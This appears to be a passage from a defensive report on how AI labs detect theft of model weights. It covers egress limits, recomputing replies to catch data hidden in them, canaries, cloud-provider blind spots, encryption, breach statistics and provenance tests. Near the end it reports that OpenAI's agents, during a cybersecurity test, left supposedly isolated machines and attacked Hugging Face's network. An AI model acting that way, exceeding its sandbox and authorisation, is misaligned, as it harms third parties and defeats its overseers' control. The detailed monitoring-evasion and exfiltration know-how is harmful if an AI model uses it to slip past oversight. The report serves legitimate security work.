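Two-party control also makes the other alarms more useful. A lab that allows access to its weights only in a few short, approved sessions has much less normal activity to learn than the State Department had with its email.

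Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own employees from stealing model weights. The standard does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. That puts it at roughly RAND's level 3, minus protection against those insiders.

The monitoring is still incomplete. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious insiders. In its risk assessment of the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reported finding errors in its monitoring and security processes. It did not think the errors posed a significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but said the same standard of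 rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

An outside tip also led Anthropic to discover in April 2026 that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and were using them for unauthorised work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the contractors' access route had been open for several weeks.

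### How egress limits buy time

Weights are far larger than most of the files thieves take, and an egress limit makes use of this. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. The time needed to send it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

| Speed | Time to send 1 TB |
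|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours |
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days |
| 0.1 MB per second | 116 days |

Storing each parameter in two bytes would double these times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression can shorten them.

The limit helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it. Suppose a lab reviews its outgoing traffic once a day and needs another day to find and cut the connection. At 100 MB per second, the thief finishes long before the first review. At 1 MB per second, the thief has at most 173 gigabytes after two days, about 17 per cent of the model, and that part would probably not run on its own. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company's security systems can block outgoing traffic when the volume looks suspicious, which would shorten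 the response.

The limit also has to apply to all machines together. If a lab allows each of 100 servers to send 1 MB per second, a thief who controls all of them can send 100 MB per second and needs only 2.8 hours.

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft ends before anyone can intervene, while one that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it. A theft that takes months or years may be hard to notice, but the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

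Limits on outgoing data are easiest to set where little data needs to leave, as in a training cluster. They are harder to set on servers that answer customers' questions, because those servers have to send data out. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a service that sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, an average of 11.6 MB per second. The lab can't set the limit below that without cutting off customers, but a thief who could use all of that traffic could take a 1-terabyte model in about a day.

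Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and gave no figures. It expected them to eventually become low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected.

### Recomputing a model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a check for the traffic that a lab cannot limit. They consider an intruder who controls a server running the model and hides parts of the weights in replies to customers. Simple filters that look for strange text could miss this, so the researchers check whether the model would have written each reply.

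The check has three steps:

1. The system that passes messages between customers and the model logs every question and reply, with the version of the model and a number called the seed.
2. A separate, well-protected verification server takes a random sample of the replies and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates if the recorded replies differ too much from the recomputed ones.

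#### What the seed adds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a reply so far reads "The meeting is on", and the model gives "Monday" a probability of 60 per cent, "Tuesday" 30 and "Friday" 10. In one common method, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "Monday" if the number is below 0.6, "Tuesday" if between 0.6 and 0.9, and "Friday" if higher.

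The software calculates these random-looking numbers from the seed, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw. If the draw was 0.42, an honest server would have written "Monday". A verifier with the seed can therefore tell that a reply of "Friday" is almost impossible, while one without it would have no reason to question the reply, because "Friday" should come up one time in ten.

The match is not always perfect, because computers round numbers as they calculate and GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are. The boundary between "Monday" and "Tuesday" might move from 0.6 to 0.599. If the draw was 0.5995, an honest server could have written either word. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each recorded token is to result from such rounding, and flag it if the likelihood is too low. In their experiments, rounding could have changed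 the choice for only about 2 per cent of tokens.

The verifier feeds the question and the recorded reply through the model together, which gives the probabilities at every position in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues say such a pass typically processes text three to ten times as fast as the model writes it. The verifier doesn't have the model write the reply again, because one different word would change everything after it.

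#### The limit on what can leave

An intruder can send information only by choosing between tokens that the verifier would accept. If the verifier would accept only one token at some position, the intruder can send nothing there. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and *n* acceptable tokens allow log₂ *n* bits. Adding these up over a reply gives an upper limit on how much data the intruder can hide in it, whatever the method.

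They calculated the most data an intruder could send out in a model's replies without being detected, testing four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was less than 0.5 per cent of what unchecked text could carry, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days.

The false-alarm rate is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 per cent in their abstract but as 0.01 per cent in their list of contributions. The first figure could mean up to five wrongly flagged tokens in a 500-token reply, and the second means about one wrongly flagged token in every 20 such replies. In either case, a lab can't treat a single flag as a break-in, so it has to combine flags by customer, request or machine. The researchers leave each lab to decide how.

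Checking a sample takes little work. If 1 per cent of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The required sample size depends on the share of replies that carry hidden data, not on total traffic.

The researchers calculated the most an intruder could send but did not stage a theft. Their largest model is also much smaller than one with a trillion parameters, and commercial services may be less predictable than their test machines, which would let an intruder send more. When they sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the next token varied at about 5 per cent of the points they mapped in the replies. On a Llama model they ran themselves, the figure was 0.2 per cent.

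#### What the check takes for granted

Rinberg and colleagues state their assumptions openly. Several are hard to guarantee on rented machines:

- **The log is complete and nobody can alter it unnoticed.** If the intruder can send a reply that the log omits or misreports, the verifier will check the wrong text.
- **The verification server is honest.** An intruder in the provider's systems might control both it and the server it checks. The lab could put it with another provider, but it needs its own copy of the weights, which someone could also steal.
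- **The intruder cannot predict which replies the lab will check.** Otherwise the intruder would use the others.
- **The intruder cannot choose the seeds.** An intruder who picked them could influence the replies without causing a mismatch.
- **The replies are the only way out.** The check does not cover physical access to the machines, employees' accounts, backups or signals such as the timing of replies.

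According to its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that replies come from a particular set of weights. It also signs all the text that its internal systems pass to one another, to detect changes made in transit. This has caught one extremely rare, harmless fault.

A lab can check only as far back as it keeps the replies. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a lab with that limit discovered a leak that had been running for 200 days, it could recompute only the last 30 days of replies.

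### Canary tokens beside the weights

A canary token is a planted credential or link that alerts its owner when anyone uses it. A file of weights normally contains only numbers, so it cannot send an alert when someone loads it. The lab has to put the canary next to the weights instead.

One way to detect a theft is to plant a different login in each checkpoint's settings file. Each login opens an account that has no other purpose, and any attempt to use it sends the lab an alert with the time and the address the attempt came from. Because the logins differ, the lab can also tell which checkpoint the settings came from. The theft must have happened after that checkpoint was saved, so the lab can start searching its logs from that time.

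The lab can also create a honeypot in the form of a decoy checkpoint, a folder of worthless files with an attractive name. No training job reads it, so a read is suspicious unless it came from the lab's own backup or scanning software. The decoy works only if the lab has turned on the data-access log for that folder.

Canaries cost little and cause few false alarms, but many thefts don't trigger them. A thief who knows which checkpoint is real doesn't need to open the decoy. The planted login raises an alarm only if someone tries it, and a thief who only wants to run the model may never do so. Criminals looking for other systems to enter are more likely to try it, but an untriggered canary is still weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

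### A copy made on the provider's side

A thief inside the provider's systems could find the weights in at least three places. Storage services keep replicas, extra copies of each file that protect against disk failure. The weights also pass through the host machine's memory when a server loads them, and the provider or the lab may have older checkpoints in backups.

The table shows what would happen to each alarm if the thief copied the weights from one of these places without using the lab's accounts or servers.

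| Alarm | What sets it off | What happens in a copy from the provider's side |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | An employee asks for the weights | Silent: nobody asks |
| Data-access log | A request to the storage service | Silent: the thief copies the files beneath the service |
| Software control | An unapproved program starts on the lab's machines | Silent: the thief's program runs on the provider's |
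| Egress limit | Too much data leaves the lab's part of the network | Silent: the data leaves through the provider's network |
| Inference verification | A reply differs from the recomputed one | Silent: the replies are all genuine |
| Decoy checkpoint | The storage service logs a read | Silent, even if the thief copies the decoy |
| Planted login | Someone tries the login | May go off if the thief also copied the settings file |

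The planted login is the exception because the alert comes from the account it opens, which the lab can keep with a different company. It would probably not help if the thief copied the host's memory, which might contain the weights but not the settings file where the login is planted.

Backups are also a partial exception. The control plane will log it if the thief restores a backup through the lab's own account, but the lab will have no such record if the provider's staff or systems copy the backup internally.

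Anthropic lists attacks on its cloud providers among the ways someone might steal its weights. It requires companies that host its models to have security equivalent to its own, including audit logs, access approvals and protection against insiders. These measures may well detect a theft, but the host would receive the alerts before Anthropic does.

A critic argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this is not enough. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in many regions, so the critic infers that the weights are in many of those companies' ordinary data centres. The critic thinks it unlikely that Anthropic can view the camera footage there or has direct access to tamper-proof records of who enters. The critic has not based this on knowledge of Anthropic's contracts, but it fits what the large providers offer their other customers.

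The critic and Anthropic's defenders also disagree about whether ASL-3 covers a thief who works for a provider. The standard covers corporate espionage but excludes insiders with access to systems that process the weights, and a manager at an Amazon data centre could fit either description. Anthropic attached its definition of insiders to the words "internal employees", which suggests it meant its own staff, so the critic has a fair argument that the exclusion does not extend to Amazon's staff.

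A lab that ran its own data centres would avoid part of this problem, because the door records and host logs would belong to it. Any copies of the weights on rented machines would remain as exposed as before. Anthropic's October roadmap adds goals for the physical security of data centres because the company is building more of its own and running more of its software directly on physical machines.

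### What encryption changes

Encryption helps most if the provider doesn't hold the key. The lab can encrypt each checkpoint on its own servers before uploading it, and keep the key outside the provider's cloud. Replicas and backups then contain only unreadable data.

A lab that encrypts its weights still won't notice if someone copies them, but anyone who wants to read the copy needs the key. If the lab runs its own key service, it has a log of every key request, which the provider cannot alter, and it can look for requests that match none of its training jobs.

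Encrypting the weights makes the key a target. A key is often only 32 bytes long, so an egress limit designed to stop a terabyte would not stop it. Rinberg and colleagues therefore warn that labs must also protect their backups and key management systems. If each checkpoint has its own key, a thief who gets one key can read only one checkpoint.

Encrypting the files does not protect the weights in host memory, where an intruder in the hypervisor might also find the key. To protect both, the lab also needs hardware that encrypts memory, and it has to release its keys only to attested machines.

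| Protection | Replicas and backups | Host memory |
|---|---|---|
| The provider encrypts the files and holds the key | Readable if the thief also gets the key | Readable |
| The lab encrypts the files and holds the key | Unreadable without the lab's key | Readable while a server uses the weights |
| The same, with protected hardware and attestation | Unreadable without the lab's key | Unreadable if the hardware protection holds |

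Every machine that loads the weights has to meet the same standard. If a lab protects its main service but tests new checkpoints on ordinary rented servers, a thief can read the weights from the test servers.

Anthropic is considering stronger isolation as well. In May 2026 it doubted that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not have matching physical security. Isolation would make the weights much harder to reach from the internet, but in a rented building the provider's staff would still be near the machines.

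### How hard a silent theft would be

Few thieves could get as far into a provider as these examples assume, and those who did would still have to collect the complete weights. A 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which means two servers with eight GPUs each. An intruder who controlled only one of the servers might get only part of the model from its GPUs. Stored files can also be spread over many disks, and the thief would need the provider's internal index to find the right pieces.

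The provider has its own defences and alarms, such as Google's code reviews and AWS's block on logging in to its hosts. A thief would have to get past them without setting off an alert, then move a terabyte of data out of the building.

People also notice suspicious activity, as a 1Password employee did when they received an email about a report nobody had requested. A lab's researchers know their own systems well, and some would probably ask why a colleague's account was reading checkpoints at night.

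This makes a strong case that a theft through the lab's own accounts would be noticed, provided that the lab has turned on its logs and someone reads them. The case is weaker for a theft on the provider's side, where the size of the weights helps detection less because a large provider moves so much data. Sending 100 MB per second uses less than 1 per cent of a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The 1Password employee saw the email because the intruder was using 1Password's own account, and copying a replica would produce no such email. Providers also miss intrusions, as Microsoft and Okta both did in 2023.

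Adding more alarms to the lab's own systems does not help it detect a thief on the provider's side. Suppose a thief in the lab's account has to get past four alarms, each of which misses half of all thefts. If the alarms fail independently, the chance that all four miss the theft is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. A fifth alarm on the lab's own servers would reduce that to about 3 per cent. A thief on the provider's side avoids all of these alarms, so the chance that they miss the theft is 100 per cent with or without the fifth. A lab worried about its provider would gain more from running its own key service, or from a contract that obliges the provider to pass on its alerts.

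## Learning of a model theft from outside

A lab may learn of a theft from someone else even if its own alarms don't go off and its provider tells it nothing. A security company or government agency might find the stolen files during another investigation, a stranger might come across the model online, or the thief might announce the theft. The lab's chances of finding out this way depend largely on what the thief does with the model.

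### How breach victims usually find out

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates break-ins for clients and publishes annual statistics on them. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025. The table shows how the victims first learned of these attacks.

| Who first noticed or told the victim | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
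| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Nearly half of the victims learned of the breach from an outside source, down from 57 per cent a year earlier. Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom, and a thief who wants to use a model has no reason to announce the theft. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, victims found 60 per cent of the breaches themselves and outside organisations found 40 per cent.

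The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Both resemble a theft of model weights more than ransomware does. Victims also tend to learn of a breach late when they hear of it from outside. According to longform.social, the median was 25 days when an outsider notified the victim and nine when the victim found the breach itself.

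Intruders can go undetected for longer than a company keeps its logs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders kept in place for nearly 400 days, so companies with the standard 90 days of logs could not see how the intruders had got in. A lab with 90 days of logs would have the same problem in more than half of the espionage cases, since their median dwell time was 122 days.

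Mandiant also reports that skilled intruders now copy virtual disks from the virtualisation layer without logging in to the virtual machine. A thief on the provider's side could take a checkpoint the same way. Kutscher links attacks on this layer to VMware's vSphere, which many organisations run on their own servers. The reports are good evidence that the method works, but not that anyone has used it inside a large cloud provider.

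These figures cover only breaches that somebody discovered and then paid Mandiant to investigate, and few of the victims were AI labs. If another 40 breaches stayed hidden for every 60 discovered, the victims would have found only 31 per cent of all breaches themselves, and outsiders 20 per cent.

### Models that appeared in public

The best-known leaks of model weights came to light because someone published the files.

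| Model | How it got out | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generators, October 2022 | An intruder entered the company's code repositories | The files circulated as a torrent (a shared download), and NovelAI announced the breach a day after it happened |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Meta had given the weights to approved researchers | A torrent appeared on the forum 4chan a week after Meta announced the model |
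| A Mistral model, January 2024 | An employee of a Mistral customer leaked a copy | An anonymous account uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Mistral confirmed the leak three days later |

Only NovelAI's leak began with a break-in. Meta and Mistral had shared their weights voluntarily, so their access logs would have shown a permitted download. Someone proposed adding the LLaMA torrent to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub to save bandwidth.

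Mistral's case is the closest to a real test of recognition, because the uploader did not say whose model it was. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model. He added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a copy. The three days are counted from the upload, though, and the employee may have had the files for much longer.

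Publishing a stolen model makes the theft easy to discover, but it also lets anyone download the model. The lab can still find out how the files were taken, though it can't retrieve the copies.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters. He did not take model weights, but his case is unusually well documented because it went to trial. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

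According to the US indictment, Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. In early December 2023, Google noticed that he had uploaded more files while in China. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. He didn't mention the earlier uploads.

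On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his past network activity and found the first year's uploads. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on days when Ding was in China.

Google discovered the main theft 19 months after it began, and needed information from outside its network to know where to look. By then, the most recent upload from the first year was 241 days old. A company that kept logs for 180 days would have found none of that year's uploads, and one that kept logs for a year would have found only those from the last four months of that first year. Google still had the records, and unlike a lab on rented machines, it owned the cameras, the building and the network.

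### Copying a model through its API

In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had alerted OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to a different kind of copying. Microsoft's security researchers had seen people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send questions to a model. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

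Someone can imitate a model without obtaining its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is known as distillation. The lab is more likely to notice this than a theft from the cloud provider's side, because every question passes through the lab's own service and appears in its usage records.

Microsoft's alert to OpenAI shows that a large partner will sometimes pass on what it sees. It is weaker evidence that a provider would report a theft from its own systems, because Microsoft was reporting someone else's conduct and had little to lose.

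### Testing a suspect model

A lab may hear that a company is selling a model suspiciously like its own. If the lab can download that model's files, it can compare their hashes with those of its own files. But training the model a little further, or storing its numbers less precisely to save space, changes the hashes, so the lab needs a test that recognises a modified copy.

#### With the suspect's weights

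*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from separate random starting values. A model consists of layers of small computing units, called neurons, whose order within a layer is arbitrary. If developers trained two models separately, neuron 17 in one should resemble neuron 17 in the other only by chance. If one model is a copy of the other, the two neurons resemble each other, usually even after further training.

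A basic version of the test goes as follows:

1. Measure how closely the neurons of the two models match, position by position.
2. Shuffle the neurons of one model and measure again. Repeat this *n* times.
3. Count the number of shuffled versions, *k*, that match at least as well as the original order.

The probability of so good a match arising by chance is at most:

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *n*)

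If none of 99 shuffles matches as well, *p* is 1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 published models and correctly identified every related pair.

A lab that compares its model with thousands of others needs a false-positive rate far below 1 per cent. If it tested 10,000 unrelated models at a rate of 1 per cent, about 100 would look like copies.

A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling the neurons, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that pairs neurons by how they respond to text instead of by position. It still worked after such changes in their experiments, but it doesn't give an exact error rate.

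If the suspect model is a copy, the lab could also compare it with each saved checkpoint. The theft probably happened after the closest match was saved, so the lab could start searching its logs from that date.

#### With only the suspect's answers

A thief can sell access to the model without showing anyone the weights. The lab then has to judge by the model's answers, which is less certain than examining the weights. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) identifies the model behind an application by sending it carefully chosen questions. With as few as eight questions, it distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

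Testing a service's answers for signs of a stolen model is accurate enough to choose which services to examine more closely, but not to accuse a company. Suppose one of 1,000 services runs the stolen model, and a test always detects it but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The lab would get about 51 matches, all but one of them false. Distillation makes false matches more likely, because a model trained on another's answers may sound like it.

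In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in the order of a lab's training examples, which a thief cannot easily know. A model memorizes examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, so the lab can check whether a suspect model shows the same pattern on the lab's examples. If the lab shuffled them at random, an independent model would show the pattern only by chance. In tests on more than 40 modified versions of open models, the probability of an independent model showing so strong a pattern was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The lab must have a record of the order, and the tested models had no more than 12 billion parameters.

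Labs can also fingerprint a model before a theft by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question. However, the thief controls the service and can change what it sends back. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely bypassed the checks of ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful to ordinary users. Many of the schemes' designers had tested them mainly against harmless changes, such as further training.

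All of these tests need a suspect. None tells a lab that a copy exists somewhere it has not looked.

### The Dragos experiment

In 2026 the security company Dragos found a way to detect theft at AI providers without access to their machines. From July to November, its researchers sent about two million prompts, each with its own canary token, to widely used AI services. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November.

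KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes how Dragos put unique web links in some prompts and, in others, real AWS keys that opened empty accounts with full logging. Each secret existed in only one prompt, so any use of it meant that someone had read that prompt. Dragos could trace the use to a particular request and identify its model, privacy setting and router (a service that passes requests on to other providers).

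The researchers also mapped the companies a prompt passed through. They included a link to an image on Dragos's server, which recorded the address of any system that fetched the image and the time it did so. They also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router added its own wrapping to the error message it received, which exposed the chain of systems behind it. They traced about 2,000 routes and found systems they could not identify on several hundred of them.

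#### Thefts the providers had missed

Dragos found attackers stealing prompts at three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July, and people were still using planted keys and links in November, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

In the largest case, the attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker got every request from those periods. The provider had rejected some of them before they reached a model, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. Turning off prompt storage would not have protected those requests. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* adds that the attackers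 almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, since the providers handled them alongside the planted ones.

Dragos could also connect two of the breaches, because someone used both providers' secrets together from a single rented server. Neither provider could have seen this in its own logs.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI services offered models at the lowest price, switched on ordinary request logging and read what customers sent. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those the sender had marked not to be collected or stored. In one case, someone posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had shown the provider only the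 first eight characters, so the person who posted the link must have had a stored copy.

A used key is stronger evidence than an opened link, because an automatic filter might open links to check for abuse. Attempts to log in with planted passwords are hard to explain innocently.

#### What the providers said afterwards

Many of the test prompts passed through the router OpenRouter. Three days after Moore's post, the company reported in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label, which means that a provider promises not to store prompts, from 125 endpoints (addresses that serve a particular model), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter said that the tests had revealed no breach of its own systems.

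The press disagrees about which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine says that these three published disclosures, but that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the companies removed. ENTER.CO summarises what each disclosed:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download samples of stored prompts from June and July.
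- Phala said that an attacker had broken into a server handling requests on 21 and 22 October, and may have had access until 8 November.
- Novita said that a configuration mistake had sent some requests to the model developer MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November.

Novita described a routing mistake, not a theft, so the three disclosures don't correspond one-to-one with the three thefts that Dragos found. Phala's dates fit the largest theft, but Dragos has not named the provider.

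#### Using the method for weights

A lab that serves its model on another company's machines could send the model prompts containing planted keys through that service. If someone used one of the keys, the lab would know that its host, or a company in between, had a leak, but not whether the leak extended to the weights. An attacker who copies requests as they enter the service may have no access to the machines that store the model.

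In Dragos's study, attackers tested some of the planted keys within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Like all canaries, planted keys only reveal thieves who try them, so Dragos's results are a minimum.

Some model files can hold a canary themselves. An older file format can include instructions that run when a program loads the model. NVIDIA describes using this to make the program look up a unique internet address, which alerts the owner. The canary fails if the thief loads the file on a machine without an internet connection or first converts it to a format that contains only numbers.

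### The Hugging Face intrusion

Dragos discovered thefts that the providers had missed. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the site where the Mistral model had appeared, discovered an intrusion from another company's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of AI agents had entered part of the company's network and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had found the intrusion earlier that week.

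Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the events from more than 17,000 log entries in hours rather than the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network. A lab that plans to analyse its logs with AI after a breach would benefit from testing a model for this in advance.

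Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI initially knew that the agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The agents had been taking a test of their cybersecurity skills. In its investigation, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on machines that OpenAI had supposedly isolated and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

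OpenAI had enough records for METR to reconstruct the agents' messages in August, but it did not recognise the attack from its own systems until about a week after it ended. The victim noticed within days. A lab can apparently miss a large amount of unauthorised outgoing activity, even from machines it believes cannot connect to outside networks.

The incident is weaker evidence about stolen weights. OpenAI's agents were running in a test environment, and a lab may more closely monitor the systems that store its weights. An attack on another company also gives that company a reason to investigate and complain. If weights had been sent from OpenAI's network to a thief's server, the thief would not have reported it.

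### A thief who keeps the model private

A thief might never publish the model, sell it or let outsiders send it questions. A government agency could run it on its own machines to analyse documents, and a company could use it to help develop its own model. Outsiders would then have no public file to compare and no service to test.

The lab might then learn of the theft because someone talks, changes employers or boasts to investors, as Ding did. Intelligence agencies sometimes discover what a foreign programme has, but they may not want to reveal how they know.

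Investigators might also find the weights while looking into something else. Thieves reuse servers, and in 2023 the State Department identified its thirteenth affected mailbox from a server the intruders had rented. Police who seized such a server might find several terabytes of numbers and not recognise them as model weights. The lab could help by giving trusted investigators a list of its checkpoints' names, sizes and hashes, though this would miss a file the thief had compressed.

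A rival's sudden progress is weak evidence of theft, because the rival may have hired good researchers, bought more computing power or distilled the model through its API. A stolen model could also be hard to recognise if the thief used it only to generate training data for another one.

The lab also learns little from hearing nothing. The formula used earlier for a provider's search that finds "no evidence" applies here too. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has stolen its model, and that a thief would have a 20 per cent chance of being exposed within a year. If a year passes without exposure, the lab's estimate of the chance of theft falls only to 8.2 per cent. If the likely thief is a careful intelligence service with a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the estimate falls only to 9.8 per cent.
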